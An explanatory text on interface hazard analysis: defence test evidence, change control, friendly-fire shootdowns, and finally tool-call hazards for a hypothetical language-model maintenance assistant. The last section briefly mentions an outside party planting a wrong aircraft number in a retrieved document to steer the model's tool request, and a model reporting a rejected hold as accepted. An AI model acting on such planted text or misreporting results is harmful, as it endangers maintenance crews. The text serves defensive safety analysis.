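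A compromise is to connect real equipment to simulated surroundings. The Missile Defense Agency did this in April 2025 to study how the THAAD missile defence system works with other systems in new deployment layouts. The agency also held a trial run before its current series of formal ground tests, and DOT&E says the trial run revealed many integration problems.

Testing the gun with the actual feed avoids relying on the simulator's assumptions. However, it shows only how one version of the feed handles the traffic flying at the time, and airfield staff may refuse to overload a service that pilots are using.

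### Live exercises and certification

Live joint exercises add crews, other transmitters and equipment from several makers to a test. An older report in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes six-hour combat scenarios in which a prototype interrogator sent coded queries to aircraft and ships equipped with Mode 5, a military identification system. The programme manager said that vendors often interpret specifications differently, and the exercise showed that the interrogator could tell friend from foe after a small change to its codes. An inspector reading each vendor's documents separately might have missed the difference in interpretation.

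Other trials found faults that would affect the gun. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a summary from about 2009, lists false targets, reliability below the required threshold and "track swapping". If two tracks swap identities as aircraft cross, a hostile aircraft could get the friendly symbol and the friendly aircraft could lose it.

DOT&E acknowledges that range safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing. Testers will not fire at an occupied friendly aircraft to check a firing block, so live trials often simulate the last step. In June 2025 a long-range radar tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and passed the data through a command network to the homeland defence system, which simulated an intercept. The test is good evidence that the data crossed the links, but weaker evidence that an interceptor would have hit the target.

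The United States also certifies joint interoperability. Under Department of Defense Instruction 8330.01, the Joint Interoperability Test Command evaluates whether a system can exchange the required information with other systems and use it. The certificate normally lapses after a fixed period, or earlier if a change affects interoperability. It is useful evidence for a safety engineer but doesn't replace Task 401, because the feed and the gun could exchange every required message correctly while the gun still treated an aircraft missing from the feed as hostile.

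### What recent US test reports contain

Recent public results on identification and data links are limited. The most relevant system is Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a US Navy network that combines radar and identification measurements from several ships and aircraft. A ship can use the combined track to engage a target, so an identification error on one ship or aircraft could contribute to a shot fired by another ship.

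*Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, a summary from about 2004, reports that the shipboard version was already in full-rate production, but problems with combat systems and data links kept operators from getting its full benefit. More recently, DOT&E reported that the Navy's test force had not operationally tested CEC as integrated on ships with the Aegis combat system, and expected to finish a follow-on test in fiscal year 2026. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for 2024 counts 24 approved test strategies and master plans and one disapproved, which was apparently CEC's. There is therefore little recent public evidence that the Aegis connection is safe, though these reports don't show that the network is unsafe.

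DOT&E's wider figures are another reason for caution. Of 26 system evaluations in fiscal year 2025, DOT&E rated the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason for the lower ratings was that the tested system did not represent the one in service. In ten of its 28 system reports, the office had too little data from early fielding or early testing to fully judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability.

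These numbers cover whole systems, so they are not failure rates for interfaces. The Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a set of connected tools for US cyber forces, is a closer match to the problem at the airfield. Its components change on different schedules, and DOT&E found no operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal year 2024 or 2025. US Cyber Command has since made the Joint Interoperability Test Command its lead operational test agency.

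### How many clean exchanges are enough

Suppose the gun's buyer wants evidence that the feed fails in fewer than one in 1,000 exchanges, with 95% confidence. The formula for clean uses of software also works here if exchanges fail independently. The test needs enough exchanges, n, that a feed failing once per 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

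The engineers therefore need 2,995 exchanges without a failure, or about 4,740 if the test plan allows one failure. Even a feed that fails only once in 10,000 exchanges has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995, and so of not passing the test that allows none.

A single aircraft sending one position message per second could supply the whole sample of 2,995 messages in 50 minutes, but the sample would contain far fewer than 2,995 independent trials. The messages would all share an aircraft, an identity code, a transponder, a server and an hour's weather. The seven-character defect, for instance, would spoil either every message or none, depending on the aircraft, and a server overload may drop 30 messages in a row.

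Suppose a test covers ten flights with 300 messages each, and every fault depends on the aircraft or the day, so a flight's messages all succeed or all fail. The 3,000 clean messages then amount to ten trials. The upper limit on the share of flights that fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, instead of the 0.1% limit for 3,000 independent messages. Spreading the same 3,000 messages over 100 flights would lower the limit to about 3%. The engineers should therefore test across many aircraft, days and traffic levels.

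It may also be better to count long gaps than lost messages. One loss in 1,000 means a missing position about every 17 minutes for each aircraft, which is usually harmless because another arrives a second later. The danger comes from a gap long enough for the computer to lose the match. To show that such gaps occur on fewer than one pass in 1,000, the engineers would need 2,995 passes without one, more than will occur in the gun's service life. Fault injection is more practical because it can show that the gun responds safely to a gap.

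### When the neighbour changes

This evidence applies to particular versions of both systems. Once a system is in service, the Department of Defense requires the programme office to keep its hazard records up to date and consider changes to interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions. The office must have procedures that make its risk specialists aware of these changes, for example by including the specialists in configuration control, the process for approving changes. If a change creates a new hazard or raises a known risk, someone with the right authority must accept the new risk.

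Task 304 similarly requires the contractor to apply the system safety process to each engineering change proposal, change notice, defect report and request to depart from a requirement, even if the change is temporary. The contractor must also analyse mishaps, including those involving similar systems. A near miss at another airfield could therefore change the gun's risk estimate. The government has to use the contract to arrange access to mishap investigations and protect confidential safety data.

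Both duties work best when a change arrives as paperwork inside the gun's own programme, but changes to the airfield feed may not arrive that way. Suppose a new version replaces the time when the airfield measured a position with the time when it sent the message. The field has the same name, length and units, so the gun accepts it. A position that is nine seconds old now looks new, and the two-second check no longer rejects it. The airfield's engineers may think the change is too small to mention. A language model provider could cause the same kind of problem by updating a model without changing its name.

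The gun's programme has three main ways to catch such a change:

- **Change notices.** The airfield can promise to send the gun's programme its release notes before installing new software. This gives the most warning, but only if the airfield's engineers realise that the change matters to the gun.
- **Version checks.** The feed can report its version, and the gun's computer can compare it with a list of tested versions. This catches a release that nobody announced, but not a change to a settings file or a landing checklist.
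- **Monitoring.** The gun's computer can compare each feed position with its own radar track. At 200 metres per second, a position nine seconds old lies 1,800 metres behind the aircraft. A lag of that size on every flight would reveal the new time stamp, although only after the change had taken effect.

The programme should use all three, because they miss different things. It also has to decide how the gun responds to an untested version. It is better to alert the crew, keep the firing block on and ask the airfield to restore the previous version than to ignore the feed, which would remove one of the two identifications from every friendly aircraft.

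British contracts can make some of this compulsory. Under section 11 of the Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-056, contractors must record the build state, or exact configuration, of each delivered item and give it to everyone the safety plan lists as needing it. This is useful if two airfields run different versions of the feed. A contractor that installs a change must give other affected organisations enough information to assess its impact. The change must also be reversible, as far as is reasonably practicable.

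The duty to monitor changes in service is narrower, covering only changes "visible to" the contractor through channels agreed with the ministry. If nobody has agreed that the gun's maker will receive the feed's release notes, the maker can comply without knowing about the new time stamp. The buyer should name those notes as a monitoring channel in the gun's safety plan and use the feed's contract to require its supplier to send them to the gun's maker.

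Section 12 adds a duty to exchange in-service data with the operators of connected systems when the data might help them diagnose a problem. The contractor must also compare its safety case with what happens in service. For the gun and the feed, a monthly comparison of missing positions and "unknown" symbols would be a good start.

Data from real use can be very informative. DOT&E called the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real-world events "highly valuable", partly because it identified software improvements and features to add to the test programme. But DOT&E had no access to the US Army's data for assessing Patriot's performance, even though Patriot had helped defend Ukraine.

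The engineers can rerun the fault injection plan in an afternoon after any change to the feed. They cannot repeat thousands of passes for every release, so they need to decide which old results still apply. A new screen colour at the airfield probably affects none of them. Changing what the time stamp means invalidates every result that depended on the age of a position, and the gun should not use the new version until someone has repeated those tests.

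## Friendly-fire incidents in which interfaces failed

The airfield gun is invented, but its worst failure has happened in real operations: air defence crews and fighter pilots have shot down friendly aircraft because an identification reply, a position or a flight schedule never reached them or was misleading when it did. Fratricide is the killing or wounding of friendly forces, or the destruction of their equipment, by their own side. Official investigations of fratricide are among the most detailed public records of how military interfaces work in use.

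Investigators write their reports for different purposes, though. A board collecting evidence for lawsuits and courts-martial will ask different questions about a radio than a board trying to prevent the next accident.

### The Tornado with a silent transponder

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an RAF Tornado strike aircraft (ZG710) was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

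Patriot is a ground-based system that combines a radar, a computer and interceptor missiles. Its job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but that its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

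The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry, explains why. The software judged a target partly by its flight profile and partly by whether it answered an identification question. The criteria were very broad because they covered many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

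The most important interface was between the Tornado's transponder and the battery's interrogator. The transponder could have identified the aircraft by replying in Mode 4, which is encrypted, or Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all Coalition aircraft used. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working but received no reply, and the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power supply failure of a kind that may not trigger a cockpit warning. If the power did fail, the transponder might not have answered a Mode 1 interrogation either, so the two modes were probably not independent protections.

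The aircrew had good reason to believe their transponder was replying. They had set the switches correctly, ground staff had tested Mode 4 before engine start, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault. But the crew would also have heard of no fault if nobody had interrogated the transponder. The board found no firm evidence that it answered anyone during the mission. Airspace planners had provided a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the crew couldn't use it because they didn't know theirs had failed.

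The battery crew mistook a silent object descending towards them for a missile, and they had little other information to judge it by. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. An N-squared diagram would have shown an interface from headquarters to the battery, but in the desert that link carried very little information. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft without a working transponder. It also suspected that the poor link had made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes.

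The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An assessor assigning a software control category to the classification software could reasonably have asked whether such a crew counted as an independent protection.

US Central Command, which had overall charge of the war, reached a narrower finding. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found that the crew had fired within their procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes. Five of its eight contributory factors concerned the battery: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement,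 firing doctrine and training, isolated operation, and identification procedures. The other three were the transponder, the aircraft's route, and misleading instructions to aircrew. Both accounts can be accurate, because Central Command described what had failed and the board also examined why one failure was enough to lead to the shootdown.

The Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* attributes the inquiry's delay partly to difficulty in getting US technical data in a format compatible with British systems.

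An analyst who applied "failure to send" to the transponder reply would have quickly found the classification rule. An analyst who then asked how the aircrew would notice the failure would have found that the cockpit had no warning for it. After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a challenge-and-response check for every aircraft after take-off, and a warning for every way the transponder could fail. For the battery, the board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

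### The F/A-18C and the crowded sky

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, as Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to the public summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries mistook the aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile and soldiers violated launch procedures. The summary does not explain the misidentification, so it is not known how the interface between radar track and classification failed.

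Theodore Postol, a professor of science and security policy at MIT, argued in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking one aircraft in the same operating mode can generate a "ghost", a false target that resembles a ballistic missile. He called this explanation a guess, but if he was right, the two batteries had a connection that nobody designed, the kind an analyst looks for in the empty cells of an N-squared diagram.

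The Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance across the whole war. It warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 identification had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than it suited this war, in which Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles.

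With a ratio like that, even rare errors add up. Suppose the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it would produce about 4.1 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so the share of apparent missiles that were friendly aircraft would be

4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%.

At one error in 1,000 sorties, the share would be 82%. Patriot crews actually shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. That rate would have looked excellent in a trial, but a trial probably could not have measured it. Testers would have needed about 61,500 sorties without such an error to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was no worse, and the Coalition flew fewer than that in the war.

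Friendly aircraft also endangered Patriot units. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that on 25 March an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar after the battery had targeted the aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the radar was an enemy missile site.

A system-of-systems hazard analysis could have exposed the problem if it had included friendly traffic as well as the threat. The analyst would have multiplied the classifier's error rate by the expected number of friendly flights and seen that the crews needed another way to recognise friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control, each of which changes a different interface.

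### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hind helicopters flying in a zone where the Coalition had banned Iraqi aircraft. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft were managing the Coalition's air traffic.

The US Congress's audit agency later reviewed the Air Force investigation. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes many separate ways in which the pilots could have learned who was in the helicopters:

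| Route to the F-15 pilots | What happened |
|---|---|
| Air tasking order, the daily list of flights | It had "as required" in place of the helicopters' flying times |
| Rule that fighters search the zone before other aircraft enter | The helicopters were already inside |
| Radio | The helicopters were on a different frequency and could not hear the F-15s talking to the AWACS |
| Mode 1 reply | The helicopters used the code for outside the zone, and the F-15s the code for inside |
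| Mode 2 reply | The helicopters sent the correct code and the AWACS received it, but the lead F-15 pilot had planned to use Modes 1 and 4 |
| Mode 4 reply | The lead pilot first reported a positive reply, then testified that it had lasted only a second |
| AWACS controllers | The crew knew about the helicopters and twice heard the F-15s report unknown contacts, but did not mention them |
| Eyesight | Each pilot made one pass and looked for between two and four seconds |

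The wrong Mode 1 code looks like a typical interface error, but correcting it might not have saved the helicopters. The president of the Air Force's investigation board blamed the code for the missing Mode 1 reply, and other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the same code inside the zone without being corrected. But GAO agreed with a later Air Force analysis that on two of the lead pilot's attempts, his settings should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. The missing replies still have no firm explanation, even though the board had testimony from 137 witnesses and laboratory tests of the equipment.

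The command interface failed less visibly. Standing orders required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS who had authority to stop an engagement. The F-15 pilots did not report theirs. The board's senior legal adviser told GAO that the pilots had reason to believe the officer was listening to their conversation with the controller. He was, but he did not intervene because he thought they had not yet committed to an attack. The pilots could take his silence for consent while he waited for them to state their intentions.

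GAO also found problems that would not appear in an interface document. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an Airborne Command Element who ordered them to break off an intercept. Officials described poor discipline and an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The helicopters posed no threat, and one official estimated that the F-15s had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and still catch them.

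Two commands investigated 14 officers, and the only court-martial ended in an acquittal. Commanders added helicopter flight times to the tasking order within 24 hours of the shootdown.

An N-squared diagram with the helicopters and fighters on its diagonal could have exposed the hazard by showing that, during a flight, the fighters depended on the AWACS for almost everything except a transponder reply and what their pilots could see. The tasking order listed the helicopters' times "as required" because their schedules were uncertain. Printing a specific time would not be enough to fix this, because if a helicopter flies an hour late, a fighter pilot may find it more suspicious than one with no listed time. Someone would also have to update the pilots in the air.

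#### Two explanations of the same shootdown

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, attributes the shootdown to what he calls practical drift, in which each unit gradually adapts its work to local needs and away from written procedure. This causes little trouble while the units seldom depend on each other. When they suddenly have to, each expects the others to be following the original rules. The helicopter crews' habit of using one code everywhere fits this pattern.

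Leveson, whose writing on STPA informed the analysis of the airfield feed, examined the same accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She puts more weight on the controls around the units. Commanders, controllers and pilots each misunderstood what the others were doing, and the feedback that should have corrected them was missing or too weak.

The two accounts largely overlap, but they lead an analyst to do different things. If practice has drifted, the written procedures describe a system that no longer exists, so someone has to watch the crews. If the controls were inadequate from the start, an analyst could find the missing feedback on a diagram. GAO's evidence partly supports both accounts. The helicopter crews' use of the outside code looks like drift, while the entry "as required" was in an official document, which suggests that the controls themselves were inadequate. Leveson's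 explanation is more useful before an accident because it gives the analyst something to search for. Snook's is a good reason to distrust the result if the analyst has not observed the crews at work.

### The battery change in Afghanistan

On 5 December 2001 a US B-52 dropped a satellite-guided bomb on an American and Afghan position north of Kandahar. It killed three US soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies. Later accounts put the Afghan toll higher.

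According to the usual explanation, an air controller on the ground had worked out the target's position with a handheld GPS receiver, but the battery ran out before he passed on the coordinates. When he replaced the battery, the receiver restarted and displayed its own position instead of the target's. He sent that position to the bomber, and the bomb landed there.

This version rests mainly on a March 2002 Washington Post report by Vernon Loeb, which cited an unnamed official. Engineers have since repeated the story in papers and lectures, but their repetition is not further evidence for it. The account is plausible but less well established than the findings on the Tornado or the Black Hawks.

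If the account is right, the battery was the only part that failed. A lost soldier wants a receiver that shows its own position when it starts up, but a bomber crew expects any coordinates from a controller to be the target's. The receiver's position and the target's have the same format and are both plausible target locations, so a simple range check would accept either.

Reviewers of an interface control document would have found this hazard by asking what the screen shows after a restart, before the user has entered a target. A blank screen, or the label "own position" beside the numbers, would have been safer. The aircrew could compare the coordinates with known friendly positions before releasing the bomb, provided that someone had sent them those positions.

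### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Early on 22 December 2024 in the Red Sea (about 11:25 p.m. UTC on 21 December), the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the ships that night. The cruiser's first missile destroyed an F/A-18F just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet, and nobody died.

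The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little training with the carrier group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (crew members who challenge a doubtful decision), and poor cohesion across the group. These are human failures, but the 152-page investigation, quoted at length in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, also describes technical interfaces that had been failing for weeks.

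The ship's identification system was one of them. Sailors reported stale data, missing Mode 5 displays, and identification data that did not correlate with CEC, the Navy's shared tracking network. Link 16, the radio network connecting the ships and jets, also dropped out repeatedly. The investigators mention a problem with Link 16's PPLI messages, in which each participant reports its own position and identity. These messages are the closest real counterpart to the airfield gun's feed of friendly positions.

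Air Force Times reports that Link 16 was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. It was working again more than two hours before the crew fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the mistake. The sailors on duty did not know that the identification system was faulty. Observers on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". For the airfield gun, "unknown" was the safer symbol only because it also blocked firing.

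The pilots also relied on an assumption. When the first crew saw a missile leave the cruiser, they thought it was aimed at a drone.

Some of the missing information was about the plan. The air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's air defence brief for that night, and the brief did not reach every unit involved. The Houthis then responded sooner than expected, and commanders gave strike jets new defensive tasks, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. His ship was responsible for the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

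Other sources of information were also weak. While a helicopter landed, the crew had to reduce the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

A voice call of "stop shooting at us" got through, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The crew fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet. It could still have mattered, because the crew had targeted a third jet.

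The investigators held the ship's captain responsible, judging his decision wrong given everything he could have known. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. But the investigators also said that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting, and Breaking Defense (2025) reports criticism of over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem was not confined to cruisers. According to TWZ, the Navy has since spent more than $55 million to address faults in the ships' Aegis combat system.

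Applying "degraded" to the identification link could have shown that the sailors at the consoles needed a reliable sign that the identification data was bad, which seems obvious now. The Navy had also not finished its operational test of CEC on Aegis ships, which could have revealed this fault but might have missed it.

### Comparing the cases

| Case and deaths | Data interface | Command interface | Human interface | Organisational interface |
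|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003: 2 | No Mode 4 reply; battery without Mode 1 codes | Battery had only a relayed link to headquarters | Crew with about a minute, trained to trust the classification | Return route planned without regard to battery positions |
| F/A-18C, 2003: 1 | Radar track classified as a missile, cause not public | Launch procedures broken | Operators trained to trust the software | Air defence systems shared little information |
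| Black Hawks, 1994: 26 | Wrong Mode 1 code; other missing replies unexplained | Pilots did not ask, and the officer who could stop them waited | One brief look each | Army flights listed "as required"; different radio frequencies |
| Bomb, 2001, as reported: at least 8 | Own position sent as the target's | Bomber crew accepted the coordinates | Screen after a battery change | Not established |
| Gettysburg, 2024: 0 | Identification data not correlating with CEC; Link 16 position problem | No cease-fire order for almost five minutes | Sailors unaware of the identification fault | Brief not sent to every unit; little time together |

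### Whether interface analysis would have prevented the deaths

The methods for working through an interface could produce most of the entries in this table, but that does not show they would have prevented the deaths. Anyone who uses them to find the Tornado's transponder fault today already knows what failed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn the outcome of an unfamiliar historical event rate that outcome as more likely than people who have not learned it, and that they cannot easily set the knowledge aside when asked to.

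The definition of an interface makes this worse because it includes people and organisations, so almost any accident involving two people also involves an interface. The table would probably be just as full if interface analysis could not have prevented any of the accidents in it.

A fairer test is whether anyone had noticed the weaknesses before the accident, and often someone had. Mode 4 had performed badly in exercises before the Iraq war. UPI (2003) reported that Nathan White, in his last e-mail home, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns, although he was describing a general danger and not a particular fault. Before the Black Hawk shootdown, officers had held a safety meeting about flight discipline, and the task force commander had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff. Gettysburg's sailors had seen their identification system fail repeatedly.

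This makes the hindsight objection weaker than it first appears, but it raises another problem for advocates of interface analysis. If people already knew about a fault and did not repair it, another document describing it may change nothing. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the Mode 4 problem never attracted enough support for a proper repair. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander in the Gettysburg case, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that the carrier group had accumulated. A hazard record can at least make someone answer for the remaining risk, which should make such failures less likely.

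The analysts would also have had to pick these hazards out of a very long list. Sixty Patriot units make 60 × 59 = 3,540 directed pairs, without counting aircraft. Treating identical units as one type reduces these pairs to a single battery-to-battery cell, but an analyst would still have to think of ghost targets when examining it. No one knows how many equally flawed interfaces never hurt anyone. Nearly all of the 41,000 sorties over Iraq avoided a Patriot shootdown, even though they flew under the same classification rules that contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

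Every case also had several causes. The RAF board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement of the Tornado, and that a delay in firing probably would have too. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the accident to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes have to line up. If closing any one hole would have saved the aircraft, specialists in training, rules of engagement and interfaces can each claim that their own field had the solution.

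An analyst can show that one minute is too short for a battery crew to check a target, but how long the crew should wait is a military judgement, because waiting is also dangerous. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. Slower firing might have saved the three airmen, but it might also have led to deaths on the ground.

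The Tornado is the best evidence for interface analysis. A routine question about how the crew would notice a failure leads to a specific repair, and the board was clear that a working reply would have prevented the shot. The Afghan bomb would be about as good an example if it were better sourced. With the Black Hawks, an analysis would probably have ensured that the fighter pilots knew about the helicopters' flights, but it could not have made them take a second look, and GAO thought it hard to predict whether even a direct call to the Airborne Command Element would have changed the outcome. Gettysburg's crew already knew about the faults, so an analysis would have helped only if it had persuaded someone to repair the identification system or tighten the rules for firing before the jets took off. The F/A-18C is not evidence for or against interface analysis until the reason for its misidentification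 is made public.

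## Finding hazards at a language model's tool calls, retrieval sources and downstream applications

Engineers can try the same listing and search steps on software built around a language model, although this use of the two military standards is an inference.

Suppose an air force squadron gives its mechanics an assistant for aircraft maintenance. When a mechanic types a question on a tablet, the assistant retrieves pages from the aircraft's manuals and earlier fault reports, then answers. It can also order parts and release work orders, which tell crews to start jobs. The assistant and the accidents it causes are hypothetical.

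### The boundary and the grid

A contractor builds the assistant's tablet app and its controller, a program that assembles the model's input, checks what the model writes and carries out the requests it permits. Other organizations own everything else. A developer rents out the model, the aircraft's manufacturer maintains the manuals, and the air base runs the systems for fault reports, work orders and parts.

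An analysis limited to the contractor's own software would leave out the work-order system, which can set people and machinery in motion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could fail, argues that assessments should often cover the whole deployed system, including the model, controller, memory, tools, credentials and environment. In British terms, the contractor's scope of analysis should cover all eight elements of the N-squared diagram below, although its scope of supply covers only two.

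| Into model | Into controller | Into manuals | Into fault reports | Into work orders | Into parts | Into tablet | Into mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODEL | Tool requests, answers | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Input text, list of tools | CONTROLLER | Search | Search | Release | Order | Answers | – |
| – | Pages | MANUALS | – | – | – | – | – |
| – | Reports | – | FAULT REPORTS | – | – | – | – |
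| – | Result | – | – | WORK ORDERS | – | Released jobs | – |
| – | Result | – | – | – | PARTS | – | The part |
| – | Questions, confirmations | – | – | – | – | TABLET | Screen |
| – | – | – | New reports | – | – | Typing, taps | MECHANIC |

Of the 56 cells, 17 list a connection. Two of these connections are inside the contractor's boundary, 13 cross it and two are entirely outside. The controller is at one end of 12 of them. The model exchanges text only with the controller, so its output can affect an aircraft only through the controller.

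The cell from fault reports to the work-order system is empty because nothing passes directly between them, but a sentence in a report can reach the model, influence its next request and so release a job. The cell from manuals to tablet is empty because the designers left out a useful link, so the mechanic sees the assistant's answer but not the manual page it came from.

### How a tool call becomes an action

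Many developers connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, as set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a release could go like this:

1. The controller asks the work-order system which tools it offers. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types.
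2. The controller puts this list into the model's input, together with the mechanic's question and any fetched pages.
3. The model writes a request that names the release tool, aircraft 271 and the job "hydraulic pressure test".
4. The controller checks that the tool exists, that the arguments fit the schema and that the mechanic has permission. It may also ask the mechanic to confirm.
5. The controller sends the request to the work-order system, which checks the arguments again and releases the job.
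6. The work-order system returns a result. The controller adds it to the model's input, and the model writes another request or an answer.

After step 3, the request is still only text, so ordinary software can refuse it at steps 4 and 5. These checks work regardless of what led the model to write the request. The protocol requires the system that offers the tool to validate inputs and control access. It only recommends that a person be able to deny a call, so a design that releases every job without human review could still conform.

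### Faults in tool calls

The failure modes that the Department of Defense lists for commands carry over with little change:

| Failure mode | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The mechanic asks for a draft work order and the model requests a release | A crew starts a job that nobody approved |
| Wrong argument | The model writes aircraft 217 instead of 271 | A crew works on the wrong aircraft |
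| Missing call | The tablet shows "job on hold", but the model never requested the hold | The job goes ahead |
| Repeated call | The model releases a pressure test that a crew has already finished | The crew pressurises a pipe that someone has since opened |
| Premature call | The model releases the test before the mechanic has fitted the new hose | Fluid sprays out at high pressure |
| Misread result | The work-order system rejects a hold, and the model reports it as accepted | A technician enters a bay that is not safe |

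A wrong argument in a tool call can lead to a death in a few steps. A mechanic replaces a hydraulic hose on aircraft 271 and asks the assistant to release the pressure test. One of the retrieved fault reports describes the same leak on aircraft 217, and the model copies that number into its request. Both aircraft exist, and the mechanic has permission to work on either, so the request passes every check. The tablet displays "Release hydraulic pressure test?" without the aircraft number, and the mechanic taps "yes". A second crew connects a pump to 217, and the pressure closes a landing-gear door on a technician working in the bay.

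An analyst should look for other causes of the same wrong number. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a risk framework for AI agents, distinguishes agent failure, outside manipulation, and tool or resource malfunction. Here, the model might copy the wrong number, someone might plant it in a document, or the work-order system might return an outdated record.

The best fix is for the controller to take the aircraft number from the job open on the tablet, so the model never writes it. The air base could also set its system to block a pressure test on any aircraft with an open job in the landing-gear bay. Adding the number to the confirmation message is easy but less effective, because a busy mechanic would have to notice two swapped digits.

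MCP's guidance often leads developers to do the opposite. If a tool has to keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, the guidance suggests that it return an identifier for the model to copy into later requests. The tool should check that the caller may use that identifier, but this check would not have helped the technician, because the mechanic had permission for both aircraft.

### How often models make these errors

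*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 256 conversations, each containing four tasks. The conversations were based on patterns in real user logs, and people checked the correct tool calls. No model completed all four tasks correctly in more than 15% of conversations.

That figure sounds worse than it is. The best model got 61% of individual tasks right, and if its errors were independent it would complete four in a row in

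0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14

of conversations, almost exactly its actual score of 14.45%. The fall within a conversation is more worrying. The same model got 78% of first tasks right but only 50% of fourth tasks, and a mechanic's shift is one long conversation. It also got only 52% right when the correct response was to ask the user for missing information. A model that guesses an aircraft number instead of asking for it would produce the accident above.

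The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do. The test also counts any departure from the expected calls as an error, even if it couldn't hurt anyone.

Models do much better on isolated calls. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of how to detect such errors, one 70-billion-parameter model got 91% of its calls completely right. Most of the models in the study regularly produced arguments with the wrong type or value. A schema check catches wrong types but misses many wrong values. Models also often fail to make a required call. Among eight small open models in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), leaving out a required tool accounted for 52% to 92% of tool-selection errors. A schema check can't catch these omissions because there is no call to check.

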